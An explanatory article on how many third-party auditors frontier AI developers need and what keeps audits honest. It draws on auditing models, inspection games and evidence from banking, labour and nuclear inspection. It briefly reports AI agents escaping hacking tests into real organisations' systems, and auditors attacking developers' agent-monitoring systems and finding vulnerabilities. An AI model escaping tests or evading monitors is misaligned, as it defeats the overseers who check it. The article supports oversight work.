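# How many third-party auditors frontier AI developers need, and what protects audits from corruption and capture

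## What a third-party audit of an AI developer is, and who carries it out

An audit is a systematic check of whether an organisation's statements are true and whether its practices meet a standard. A third-party audit is one done by outsiders. In artificial intelligence (AI), such audits apply mainly to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies publish promises about how they will test a model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and respond if it proves risky. Most of the evidence on whether they keep those promises is internal, so customers and governments cannot see it.

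If a law required an audit of every frontier AI developer tomorrow, how many auditors would that take, and could anyone trust their reports? These questions became practical in 2026, after AI agents (models that act on a computer on their own) escaped tests of their hacking skill and got into the systems of real organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In late September, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document that promised work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that California passed two laws on AI auditors and nearly 30 countries backed a call for independent evaluations.

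### How an audit differs from other checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both activities require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so testing a chatbot through its public website is not an audit in this sense, though it may be valuable.

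Developers already go through audits on one narrow subject, information security. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic holds an outside certificate under the international standard ISO 27001. Nothing comparable exists for model safety. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that there is no standard for a rigorous AI audit, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledges that technical standards for testing model capabilities are also lacking.

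Verifying claims is therefore currently easier than judging practices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, checked a developer's claims when it examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which included a section on the danger of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because Anthropic relied on a survey about model use whose sample size and framing METR considered too weak to show much.

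A model evaluation covers less than an audit. Evaluators put questions or scenarios to an AI system and analyse the responses to learn what it can do or whether it misbehaves. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, for which OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw text of the model's reasoning. An audit can use such a test, but a score on software tasks doesn't show how well the developer protects the model from theft or who in the company can overrule a worrying result. The score may not show much about the model either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

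A compliance review assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework, a written policy for keeping catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, and Anthropic and the technology company G42 have committed to commissioning outside compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues distinguish these from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. A developer with a weak framework could pass a compliance review every year. Homewood and colleagues prefer the word "review" to "audit" because an audit usually involves more formal procedures, gives a higher level of assurance and often concerns a legal duty.

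In a government inspection, a public official inspects the company under legal authority. The company doesn't choose the inspector or negotiate the terms of the visit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cybersecurity at American nuclear plants, where public bodies and the operator's staff gather the evidence together, but only public bodies judge it.

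Continuous supervision has no end date. Bank regulators, for example, station resident examiners inside the largest banks to catch risks before they reach the public. Anthropic drew that comparison in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), when it gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Both arrangements are continuous, but they are much less alike in authority, because bank examiners act for the state and METR's team is there at Anthropic's invitation. There is still good reason for the work to be continuous, since developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, and an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn.

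### What auditors examine, and the steps they take

Stein and colleagues sort AI audits by their object: the developer's governance, its security, or the model.

In a governance audit, auditors mostly read the company's documents and check whether its practice matches them. They want to know how much risk the company has said it will tolerate, who is responsible for which decisions, how it manages its data, and what it will do in an emergency. A security audit tests whether someone could access the company's technology and data without permission, through its networks or by physically entering its buildings.

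Model audits vary far more in depth. The simplest use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks such as multiple-choice questions. Adversarial testers go further and try to provoke the model into harmful output. They may work "black-box", seeing only the model's inputs and outputs, "white-box", seeing its internal workings as well, or "gray-box", somewhere in between. The broadest audits study how a model affects its users and society, but methods for parts of this do not exist yet.

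Whatever is being audited, the work has three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. To find out whether a model has knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, for example, an auditor first has to choose or write suitable questions and turn them into working software, which takes biologists as well as engineers. The auditor then runs the test, which often takes a good deal of engineering to make the software and the model work together. Finally, someone has to decide what the score means, whether more tests or corrective measures are needed, and what to put in the report.

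One party need not do all three. For radio devices in the United States, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors. OpenAI also divided the work before it released gpt-oss, a model with openly available weights. It wanted to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further, but few organisations outside the large developers could run such an experiment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company therefore ran the tests itself, and outside assessors criticised its methods and results over several weeks. The company changed its procedure in response. But assessors in that position depend on the auditee (the company under audit) to give them complete information.

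The division also affects how many auditors are needed. Governance audits need people with a compliance background, security audits need security professionals, and adversarial tests need machine-learning engineers paired with specialists in fields such as virology. These people cannot easily replace one another. A developer also needs more than one kind of audit, because risk arises from the way models, hardware and company decisions interact. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model used only inside the company can still do harm, which a test of the public product would miss.

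### Four kinds of auditor

Who should take these steps depends on what each kind of auditor can provide. Stein and colleagues distinguish four kinds of auditor and compare their independence (freedom from conflicts of interest), resources, competence and access to evidence.

| Kind of auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff of the developer | Low: they serve the company's private interests | Directly available | Know the product in detail | Already inside |
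| Auditors whom the auditee chooses and pays | Weak: leniency helps them win the next contract | Flexible, from a private market | Specialised experts | Depends on security clearance |
| Auditors whom a public body appoints | Stronger: quality helps them win the next contract | Slowed by public tendering | Specialised experts | Depends on security clearance |
| Public bodies themselves | Strong: they answer to public scrutiny | Inflexible | Can build it if the public cares enough about the risk | Legal mandates and clearances |

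Internal staff are not third parties, though they will usually help collect the evidence. The two kinds in the middle may be the same firms with the same experts, but they differ in who decides on their next contract.

The table shows ideal types that Stein and colleagues drew from the auditing literature. They add that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also sell consulting services. They then compared auditing regimes in nine industries, mostly American. Public bodies took a larger part where the potential harm was high and uncertain, where checking was costly and the information sensitive, and where a few firms dominated the market. Their part was larger in aviation and nuclear energy than in radio devices and company accounts. The study shows how states have arranged auditing but did not measure whether the arrangements worked, so its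 advice for AI assumes that a regime does well when its auditors fit the risk.

On that basis they recommend that public bodies take part directly in gray-box and white-box tests for the gravest dangers, and that a private market under public oversight handle governance audits, security audits and simpler model tests. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, because they do not want to rely entirely on governments for the necessary expertise, staff and speed. Much of the disagreement is about how fast a state can hire. A public institute's independence and legal powers are good reasons to prefer it if it can build up the skills in time, but otherwise its tests will lag behind the models.

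### Who does the work at the end of 2026

So far, a handful of small organisations, mostly nonprofits, do most third-party auditing of AI developers. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Redwood Research has joined METR in some investigations, SecureBio covers biological risks, and Irregular has assessed an OpenAI model. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is a commercial newcomer. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) campaigns for third-party auditing. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) covers its founding.

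METR describes its terms in the most detail. It is funded by donations, and METR's *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports since March 2023. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, and the three done without company involvement all cover the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models.

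The teams are very small. In March 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish freely, apart from redactions, which they may dispute in public. The top tier, which includes only METR, adds access close to an employee's but still excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical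 and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Its need for approval is in tension with Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators of frontier models, which, according to Infobae, include expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restraint.

Anthropic pays Faculty directly, and Tom's Guide reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025.

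OpenAI's published terms, from November 2025, are more restrictive about publication. Assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company reviews and approves what they write, which it says is for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor regardless of the result, and some decline payment. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR obtained better terms for a pilot with several developers, in which no company could veto the joint publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that in return, any participant could withdraw silently partway through and could redact its own non-public information. In October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and was committed to embedding them in the company, according to CNBC.

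METR does not fit neatly into any of the four kinds. Stein and colleagues group selection by the auditee with payment by the auditee, but METR has refused payment while still needing the developer to give it access. A developer can therefore still put pressure on METR by declining the next evaluation, even though it has no fee to withhold.

Governments do some of the testing themselves, chiefly through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues report that these bodies' pre-release tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with knowledge of intelligence analysis and cyberattack that private evaluators would struggle to match. As its title suggests, the testing is a collaboration between a company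 and public bodies, which leaves the testers in a weaker position than nuclear inspectors. Britain and the United States also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of such bodies whose ten members include the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network has issued a first guide to good practice, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), and UK AISI (2026) presents the network's guidance as support for third-party evaluators.

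Auditors appointed by a public body are the rarest kind in AI. METR's contract with the European AI Office is close to such an appointment, but it covers technical advice and provides only a small part of METR's income. California may change this. One of its new laws sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ AI evaluators. The governor has also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems.

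## What makes an inspection effective, and where the number of inspectors enters

The teams that audit AI developers are small, but how much an extra auditor would add depends on every stage of the audit, from choosing what to examine to responding to an unfavorable report. The same is true of inspections at factories and nuclear plants.

### The chance of catching a fault

Suppose a company has promised to maintain n controls, which are safeguards or procedures such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model. One control is faulty. An auditor has time to examine m of the controls and picks them at random, so the faulty one is in the sample with probability m/n, the audit's coverage. If it is in the sample, the auditor notices the fault with probability d, the audit's detection rate. The auditor therefore catches the fault with probability dm/n.

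An audit misses the fault with probability 1 − dm/n. If the fault persists and the audits are independent, all c audits miss it with probability (1 − dm/n)^c, so at least one catches it with probability 1 − (1 − dm/n)^c.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example with 20 controls. The auditor examines 8 of them and notices 80% of the faults in those 8, so one audit catches a given fault with probability 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32. Three annual audits catch it with probability 1 − 0.68³ = 0.686, but by then the fault may have been doing damage for years.

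Coverage can be much lower than 8 in 20. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, senior managers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once said that its inspectors witnessed or otherwise evaluated 5% of a plant's activities in a year. At that coverage, even an inspector who never overlooks anything has only a one-in-twenty chance of catching a fault in a randomly chosen activity. The commission's inspectors should do better on the most dangerous faults, because they watch far more work on emergency generators than on light bulbs.

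A widespread problem is much easier to find than a rare one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether a developer's staff still understand the research that AI does for them. If a quarter of these checks would fail, 17 chosen at random have a 99% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If only one in a hundred would fail, it takes 459 checks to reach the same 99%. A small team can therefore find out that a company is generally careless, but it has little chance of finding a single fault that lets someone steal a model.

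The formula for repeated audits also assumes that each audit is independent of earlier ones. This is often false, because an inspector who overlooked something last year may well overlook it again. Jin and Lee found that inspectors new to a restaurant differed from returning inspectors, partly because the new inspectors saw it with fresh eyes.

AI tools make this problem worse if auditors rely on the same model as the company they audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) models auditors who each miss 10% of faults. Two independent auditors would both miss only 1% of faults. But if nine-tenths of the misses come from weaknesses that all the auditors share, even an unlimited number of auditors would miss up to 9%. These values are illustrative, but the paper also cites a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families together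 provided about as much information as two independent judges.

### From a caught fault to a consequence

Catching a fault changes nothing if the auditor keeps quiet about it or if nobody acts on the report. Let h be the chance that the auditor honestly reports a fault after finding it, and e the chance that the report has consequences, such as a fine, a lost contract or a delayed release. The chance that a fault leads to a consequence is then

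p = (m/n) · d · h · e.

In *Strengthening the Weakest Links*, Akella and Cannon (2004) studied the end of this chain in four countries' enforcement of environmental law and found serious weaknesses at every stage from detection to conviction. They argue that if officials catch and arrest more poachers but courts still convict few of them, poaching remains nearly as attractive as before.

The table below uses the earlier example with 20 controls. It assumes that every report has consequences (e = 1) and that the detection rate stays at 0.8, but that auditors at first report only a quarter of what they find (h = 0.25). The quarter is illustrative and not taken from any industry.

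| Situation | Controls examined | Chance of an honest report (h) | Chance of a consequence (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Twice as many auditors | 16 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Enough auditors to examine everything | 20 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Same auditors, all honest | 8 of 20 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Twice as many auditors, all honest | 16 of 20 | 1 | 0.64 |

In this example, doubling the number of auditors doubles p, while making them honest quadruples it. The company's overseers could hire enough people to examine every control and still get a lower p than if the original team reported truthfully. If auditors already reported 80% of what they found, perfect honesty would raise p by only a quarter, while doubling the number of auditors would still double it. In general, the lowest factor has the most room to improve.

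Because the factors multiply, increasing either the number of auditors or their honesty makes the other more valuable. Each extra control examined adds 0.04 to p if the auditors are honest and 0.01 if they are dishonest. If any factor is zero, extra auditors add nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model has the same structure. In one of its cases, a regulator appoints excellent auditors, but they have to rely on logs that the company can rewrite. These auditors have no chance of detecting two of the model's four kinds of fault, because no trustworthy record of those faults exists.

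When p is low, a clean report is also weak evidence that a company is sound. If half of all companies have a fault of this kind, a clean report from the auditors at the starting point lowers the chance that a company has one only from 50% to about 48%. If the same auditors were honest, the chance would fall to about 40%.

In the example given by Darapaneni and colleagues, examining more controls would help more than raising the detection rate, because detection is already good and coverage is poor. Doubling the number of controls examined would raise the chance of catching the fault from 0.32 to 0.64, while raising the detection rate from 0.8 to a perfect 1 would raise it only to 0.40. The example therefore does not support their conclusion that the way to improve audits is "not more auditors" but a higher detection rate or better targeting.

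Their case is stronger on cost. Automated checks are nearly free once they exist, and they can examine every control that software can judge, such as whether the company logged who opened a file. Software is less help with questions like the one METR faced over Anthropic's risk report, which was whether a staff survey was good enough to support the conclusion.

Targeting can also make detection much more likely without any new staff. If there is an 80% chance that the fault lies in ten known controls, an auditor who spends all eight examinations there catches it with probability 0.8 × 8/10 × 0.8 = 0.51, up from 0.32. But the company may learn which ten controls nobody examines and cut corners there. *Comprehension Audits* recommends choosing some audits at random to track trends, and a random share would also make it harder for the company to predict which controls will be examined.

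Adding auditors therefore makes sense where competent and honest auditors lack the time to examine most of what matters, but not where coverage is already high, where software can do the examining, or where reports are false or have no effect.

### When a company decides to comply

Audits can also work on companies before anyone finds a fault, by making violations a bad bet. If complying costs K, and being caught would cost the company L in fines and lost business, a company that cares only about money complies when

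K < p · L.

This way of thinking about enforcement dates from the eighteenth century, especially the work of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, and the economist Gary Becker first formalised it in economics in a 1968 essay. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from their other options. At the starting point in the table, where p is 0.08, the loss must be more than 12.5 times the cost of complying before compliance is the cheaper choice. With honest auditors, that threshold falls to just over three times the cost.

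Darapaneni and colleagues apply a similar condition to India's data protection law. They assume that compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, that the maximum fine is 2.5 billion and that reputational damage would add 1 billion. Complying is then cheaper whenever the chance of a breach that the authorities detect and punish is above about 3%. They infer that the fines are large enough and that compliance depends on the regulator's capacity to detect violations, so companies will not comply even with a good law if the regulator is under-resourced. This seems inconsistent with their advice against more auditors.

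A company complies only when p exceeds its threshold, so an extra auditor may have a large effect or none. In the example, doubling the number of dishonest auditors raises p from 0.08 to 0.16, which is enough to make a company with a threshold of 0.10 comply. It makes no difference to a company with a threshold of 0.05, which was already complying, or to one with a threshold of 0.30, which continues to violate. The effect of hiring therefore depends on how many companies have thresholds between the old and new values of p.

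In the formula, doubling the chance of a consequence has the same effect as doubling the loss, but people may respond more to the chance. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment matters more than its size. *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, recommends making arrest more certain rather than making sentences longer.

For companies, the follow-up to an inspection seems to matter at least as much as the inspection. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a fine for water pollution cut the violation rate across a US state by about two-thirds in the following year. An additional fine reduced violations far more than an additional inspection did, and non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. The fine deterred other plants almost as much as the plant that was fined, which Shimshack and Ward attribute to the regulator's reputation.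 Companies seem to act on their own estimate of p and to revise it when another company is fined.

### How companies and auditors react to each other

So far p has been fixed, but companies can lower it. Sanchirico, in *Detection Avoidance*, criticizes theories of law enforcement for focusing too much on how investigators uncover evidence and too little on how violators hide it. A company could also split one large violation into small ones. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) gives an example in which halving the size of a manipulation makes detection a quarter as likely. If auditors would catch the whole manipulation 80% of the time, they would catch at least one of two halves only 36% of the time. A detection rate measured on careless companies may therefore be far too high for deceitful ones. Brundage and colleagues similarly grade some audits as able to expose negligence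 but not to satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat.

Auditors react as well, and game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses the example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger has no financial reason to cheat if the chance of a check, multiplied by the fine, is at least the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that means checking one trip in twenty. But if everyone paid, the inspectors would earn nothing from fines and would want to check less, and cheating would then pay again. In equilibrium, inspectors check some trips and some passengers cheat.

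This can prevent higher penalties from improving compliance. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties" in such games, in which a larger penalty makes the auditor inspect less often and leaves compliance unchanged, because compliance depends only on the auditor's own costs and rewards. One way out is for the inspector to announce a level of inspection and stick to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. A law requiring a thorough audit of AI developers every year, regardless of the previous year's result, would create this kind of commitment, but it would also require enough auditors to carry out the audits.

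Deterrence doesn't work on companies that want to comply but don't know how. The US Environmental Protection Agency offers such companies help. Stafford's *Do 'Carrots' Work?* describes how this assistance became more important to the agency between 1998 and 2008, while its enforcement staff fell from around 3,900 full-time equivalents to 3,400. An audit can help such a company in a way that a larger fine would not, because the auditor may tell it what is wrong. AI developers may often be in this position, because nobody has settled how to test for some of the dangers they have promised to control.

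Some harms are also too large for any penalty to deter adequately. A fine cannot take more than the offender owns, so it deters too little when the harm exceeds that amount (Polinsky and Shavell 2005, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*). A low p weakens deterrence further. A company worth $10 billion that faces p = 0.08 has an expected loss of at most $800 million, even if the harm could run to hundreds of billions. For harms on that scale, auditors have to find the fault in time for someone to fix it or stop the release. Later audits do not help, so the relevant figure is the chance that the one audit before release catches the fault.

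### What statistics about inspectors can mean

Researchers usually test whether the number of inspectors matters with a regression, a calculation that estimates how compliance changes with one factor while holding others fixed. The number of inspectors could matter a lot even if it no longer predicts compliance once the regression includes a measure of how effective they are.

Regulators tend to send inspectors where they expect trouble. A region with many inspectors may then have many violations, even if every inspector prevents some. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* describes this problem for nuclear plants, where how closely a plant is monitored may depend on how safe the monitors think it is. To measure the inspectors' effect, researchers need a change in staffing that has nothing to do with compliance, such as a hiring freeze across a whole government.

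Staffing may also affect how effective inspections are. Inspectors with fewer sites each have more time to notice problems, and a larger team can pair an engineer with a virologist. In some audits, a small sample reduces the detection rate to zero. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a way to check whether an AI model does suspiciously well on the published version of a test compared with reworded versions. With a sample of 100 questions, the audit never detected a planted advantage of up to ten percentage points. A regression that holds the detection rate fixed leaves out these benefits of having more inspectors. It estimates only what more inspectors would add if each one inspected as well as before.

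On the other hand, a regression that leaves out effectiveness may overstate the effect of inspector numbers, because a government that pays for many inspectors may also train them better. A RAND review for the US Department of Labor examined research on how personnel practices affect the work of labour inspectors, and an agency can change those practices without hiring anyone. A measure of "effectiveness" can also include numbers by accident if it records the total compliance an inspectorate achieves, because that total already reflects the size of the staff.

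An ordinary regression also adds effects together, while the factors in p multiply. If half the countries in a sample have honest inspectors and half have inspectors who never report anything, then with the figures from the table, doubling the number of inspectors raises p by 0.32 in the honest countries and by nothing in the others. A regression that adds the effects of honesty and the number of inspectors would estimate a gain of 0.16, which is wrong for every country. Researchers can avoid this by letting the effect of the number of inspectors vary with honesty, but to estimate that variation they need enough honest and dishonest countries with both large and small inspectorates.

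Compliance, the outcome that matters, is the hardest thing to measure because researchers rarely see it directly. They instead count the violations that inspectors record, which depends on how well the inspectors look. Suppose that 60 of 100 companies violate a rule and inspectors catch a fifth of them, recording 12 violations. If better inspection triples the chance of being caught and the number of violators falls to 20, inspectors again record 12, even though violations have fallen by two-thirds. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) analyse this problem in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* and conclude that detection statistics alone need not be informative about the quality of monitoring.

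In *Nuclear Power* (2013), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared inspections across the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's four regional offices. The office with the fewest reactors and inspection hours had recorded the most low-level findings. Its plants may have been worse, or its inspectors may have recorded problems more readily, but the commission had not analysed the differences fully enough to know. Serious findings varied less between regions, so they are probably safer to compare.

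Researchers can try to estimate violations and detection rates separately. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein 1989) used more than a thousand inspections to estimate how often plants broke the rules, how often inspectors missed violations, and how detection rates varied among inspectors. Jin and Lee relied on different inspectors visiting the same restaurant. There are too few AI audits and auditors for either method, but an overseer could still plant known faults and count how many the auditors find, or send a second team to repeat a sample of audits.

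## Whether more inspectors bring more compliance: evidence from other industries

Nobody has audited enough AI developers to learn whether more auditors would make developers keep more of their promises. But governments have inspected factories and banks for decades, and in a few cases the number of inspectors or visits changed for reasons unrelated to how well companies behaved. Those cases are much more informative than comparisons between countries with many inspectors and countries with few.

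### Comparisons between countries

In 2006 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, indicated that it would be concerned if industrial economies had fewer than one labour inspector per 10,000 workers, economies in transition fewer than one per 20,000, or less developed countries fewer than one per 40,000 (Kathayat, Mohd Tohir and colleagues, *OSH inspector ratio to strengthen decent workplace safety and health*, 2026). These thresholds probably reflect what governments can afford, because the ILO set the lowest one for the poorest countries, whose workplaces are not the safest. No ILO convention requires a particular ratio.

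Kathayat and colleagues compared recent figures for 85 countries and territories with these yardsticks, and found that 38 fell short.

| Income group | ILO yardstick | Below | About level | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 per 10,000 workers | 23 | 5 | 17 |
| Upper-middle | 1 per 20,000 workers | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Lower-middle and low | 1 per 40,000 workers | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The United States had 0.07 inspectors per 10,000 workers, which put it level with Myanmar at the bottom of the list.

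Kathayat and colleagues ran more than twenty regressions of injury rates on inspector ratios, separately for each country income group and for Malaysia and the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, and found no reliable relationship. Malaysia came closest, with a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. This means that a pattern at least this strong would turn up about one time in twenty if inspectors made no difference. The direction of the relationship also varied. Among high-income countries, those with more inspectors had slightly fewer deaths but more non-fatal injuries, while among the poorest countries, those with more inspectors had more of both. An earlier study by Gómez-García and colleagues, which Kathayat and colleagues cite, also found no general association between the number of inspectors and the number of accidents.

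These results are too weak to show that inspectors make no difference. The regressions started with 43 high-income countries, 21 upper-middle-income countries and only 12 poorer ones. A test of this kind will often miss correlations weaker than about 0.7 with 12 countries, or about 0.4 with 43, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The data are also poor. Two ILO tables give different inspector ratios for the same country (for Burkina Faso, 0.31 and 0.47), and some ILO figures are more than ten years old. Injury rates are even harder to compare. In 2023 Saskatchewan recorded about sixteen times as many non-fatal injuries per worker as Malaysia, but less than four times as many deaths. Deaths are hard to hide, so much of the difference in injuries probably comes from what each place records. A country that hires more inspectors may also start to record injuries that employers used to conceal.

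Better data would not settle the question of cause, because the inspector ratio was the only explanatory factor in the regressions. They do not account for how dangerous a country's industries are, whether its government hired inspectors because accidents were rising, or how strict its labour laws are. The economists Ravi Kanbur and Lucas Ronconi have found that countries with strict labour laws tend to enforce them weakly, so a country with few inspectors may also have rules that are unusually hard to comply with. In Saskatchewan, the inspector ratio stayed between 1.0 and 1.3 from 2017 to 2024 while the non-fatal injury rate fell by a quarter, so something other than staffing must account for most of that fall.

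Kathayat and colleagues nevertheless propose baseline ratios, such as 0.87 to 1.5 inspectors per 10,000 workers for high-income countries. The lower figure is the median of what those countries have now. Half of any group is below its median, whether or not the group as a whole has enough inspectors, so the median cannot show how many are enough. Any attempt to set the number of AI auditors from current staffing at existing institutes has the same problem.

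### When staffing changes for unrelated reasons

The American banking regulator for the ninth district lost most of its supervisors in 1983 because it moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. At the time, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised the country's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mostly lent money to home buyers. Texas had been trying to get the ninth district's headquarters since the 1950s, but Arkansas politicians resisted until they lost influence in Washington. The official reason for the move was that Dallas was easier to reach.

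The bank moved within months and offered its staff little help with relocating. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division resigned, including the chief. Most of those who stayed were clerks and assistants, and only two worked in the field. Those two split almost 500 thrifts across a district of 550,000 square miles, or about 250 each. Later in the savings and loan crisis, a normal load was no more than three thrifts per supervisor.

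Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with thrifts elsewhere that had to follow the same regulations. New laws had recently allowed thrifts to make riskier property investments, and the thrifts that had lost their supervisors increased these investments by about 7 percentage points more, as a share of assets, than the others did. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger. Thrifts had so little capital that even modest losses on the extra property investments would have brought many close to insolvency.

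More of these thrifts later failed, and their failures cost taxpayers more, partly because insolvent thrifts stayed open longer. Commercial banks in the same area had a different supervisor and did not show this pattern, so the local economy probably doesn't explain it.

It took years to rebuild the staff, in part because the federal government was cutting jobs. In 1986 the national regulator brought in 250 people from other districts for six weeks of intensive work, according to a presentation by Kandrac and Schlusche. In an earlier version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) report that the extra risk-taking stopped after the outside staff arrived. Because risk-taking rose after the supervisors left and stopped rising after their replacements came, it is easier to believe that supervision made the difference.

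This is the clearest case in which the number of supervisors mattered, but it compares ordinary supervision with almost none, so it can't show what a regulator would gain by going from 40 supervisors to 80. The district also lost its most experienced people, so the two remaining agents may have been less effective than two typical agents.

The thrifts were also overseen by both examiners and supervisors. Examiners checked the books for technical violations, but they could not order a correction or judge what a loan was worth. Supervisors acted on the examiners' reports and could press a thrift's directors to change course. The district lost far more supervisors than examiners at first, but the upheaval also caused a sharp drop in examinations, which did not return to their earlier number until 1986. The larger loss of supervisors therefore does not by itself show that consequences mattered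 more than detection. The published version, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treats the loss of both supervision and examination as the cause.

Extra supervision seems to have an effect even when every bank already has supervisors. American bank supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each region, so a bank may get more of it simply because its region has no bigger ones. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares these top-ranked banks with similar banks that rank lower. The top-ranked banks held less risky loans and were less sensitive to downturns in their industry, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. However, the comparison depends on how well the banks are matched, and being the largest bank in a region may bring other differences too.

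#### Colombia's rounding rule

The best evidence on how the number of inspectors affects compliance comes from Colombia. The United States wanted better protection for workers there before approving a trade agreement, so in 2011 Colombia promised to create 480 new labour inspector posts over four years. The total number of inspectors rose from 353 in 2010 to 771 in 2015. Pignatti (2026) studied what the new inspectors achieved in *Labor-Law Compliance in an Informal Labor Market*.

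The labour ministry sent more inspectors to the departments (Colombia's regions) where it expected more violations, so Pignatti could not simply compare departments and instead used the rounding in the ministry's allocation formula. In each yearly round, the ministry scored every department's risk of violations. In the first round, the score combined 18 indicators, such as the number of temporary employment agencies and the importance of ports and palm oil. The ministry multiplied each department's share of the national total by the number of new posts, which was 100 or 140, and rounded the result to a whole number. A department with a result of 3.4 was due three inspectors, and one with 3.6 was due four.

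Two such departments had almost the same estimated risk, but one was due one more inspector. If workers in that department were later better off, the extra inspector was probably the reason. Departments could hardly manipulate the rounding, because the scores came from past official statistics and depended on every other department's figures. Pignatti also checked that departments just above and below the cutoff had looked similar beforehand, for example in employment rates and in how many workers had written contracts.

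The outcome data came from a household survey with about 2.4 million respondents over the four years. Workers reported whether they had a contract or a pension, so the results do not depend on how many violations inspectors recorded.

An additional inspector raised the share of people with various job benefits by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points from a starting level of 15–20%, a relative increase of around 2%. The effect was clearest for written contracts, pension coverage and excessive working hours. It was smaller and not statistically significant for severance pay, paid holidays and health coverage. The average department had about 21 inspectors during the reform, so adding one increased staff by roughly 5%.

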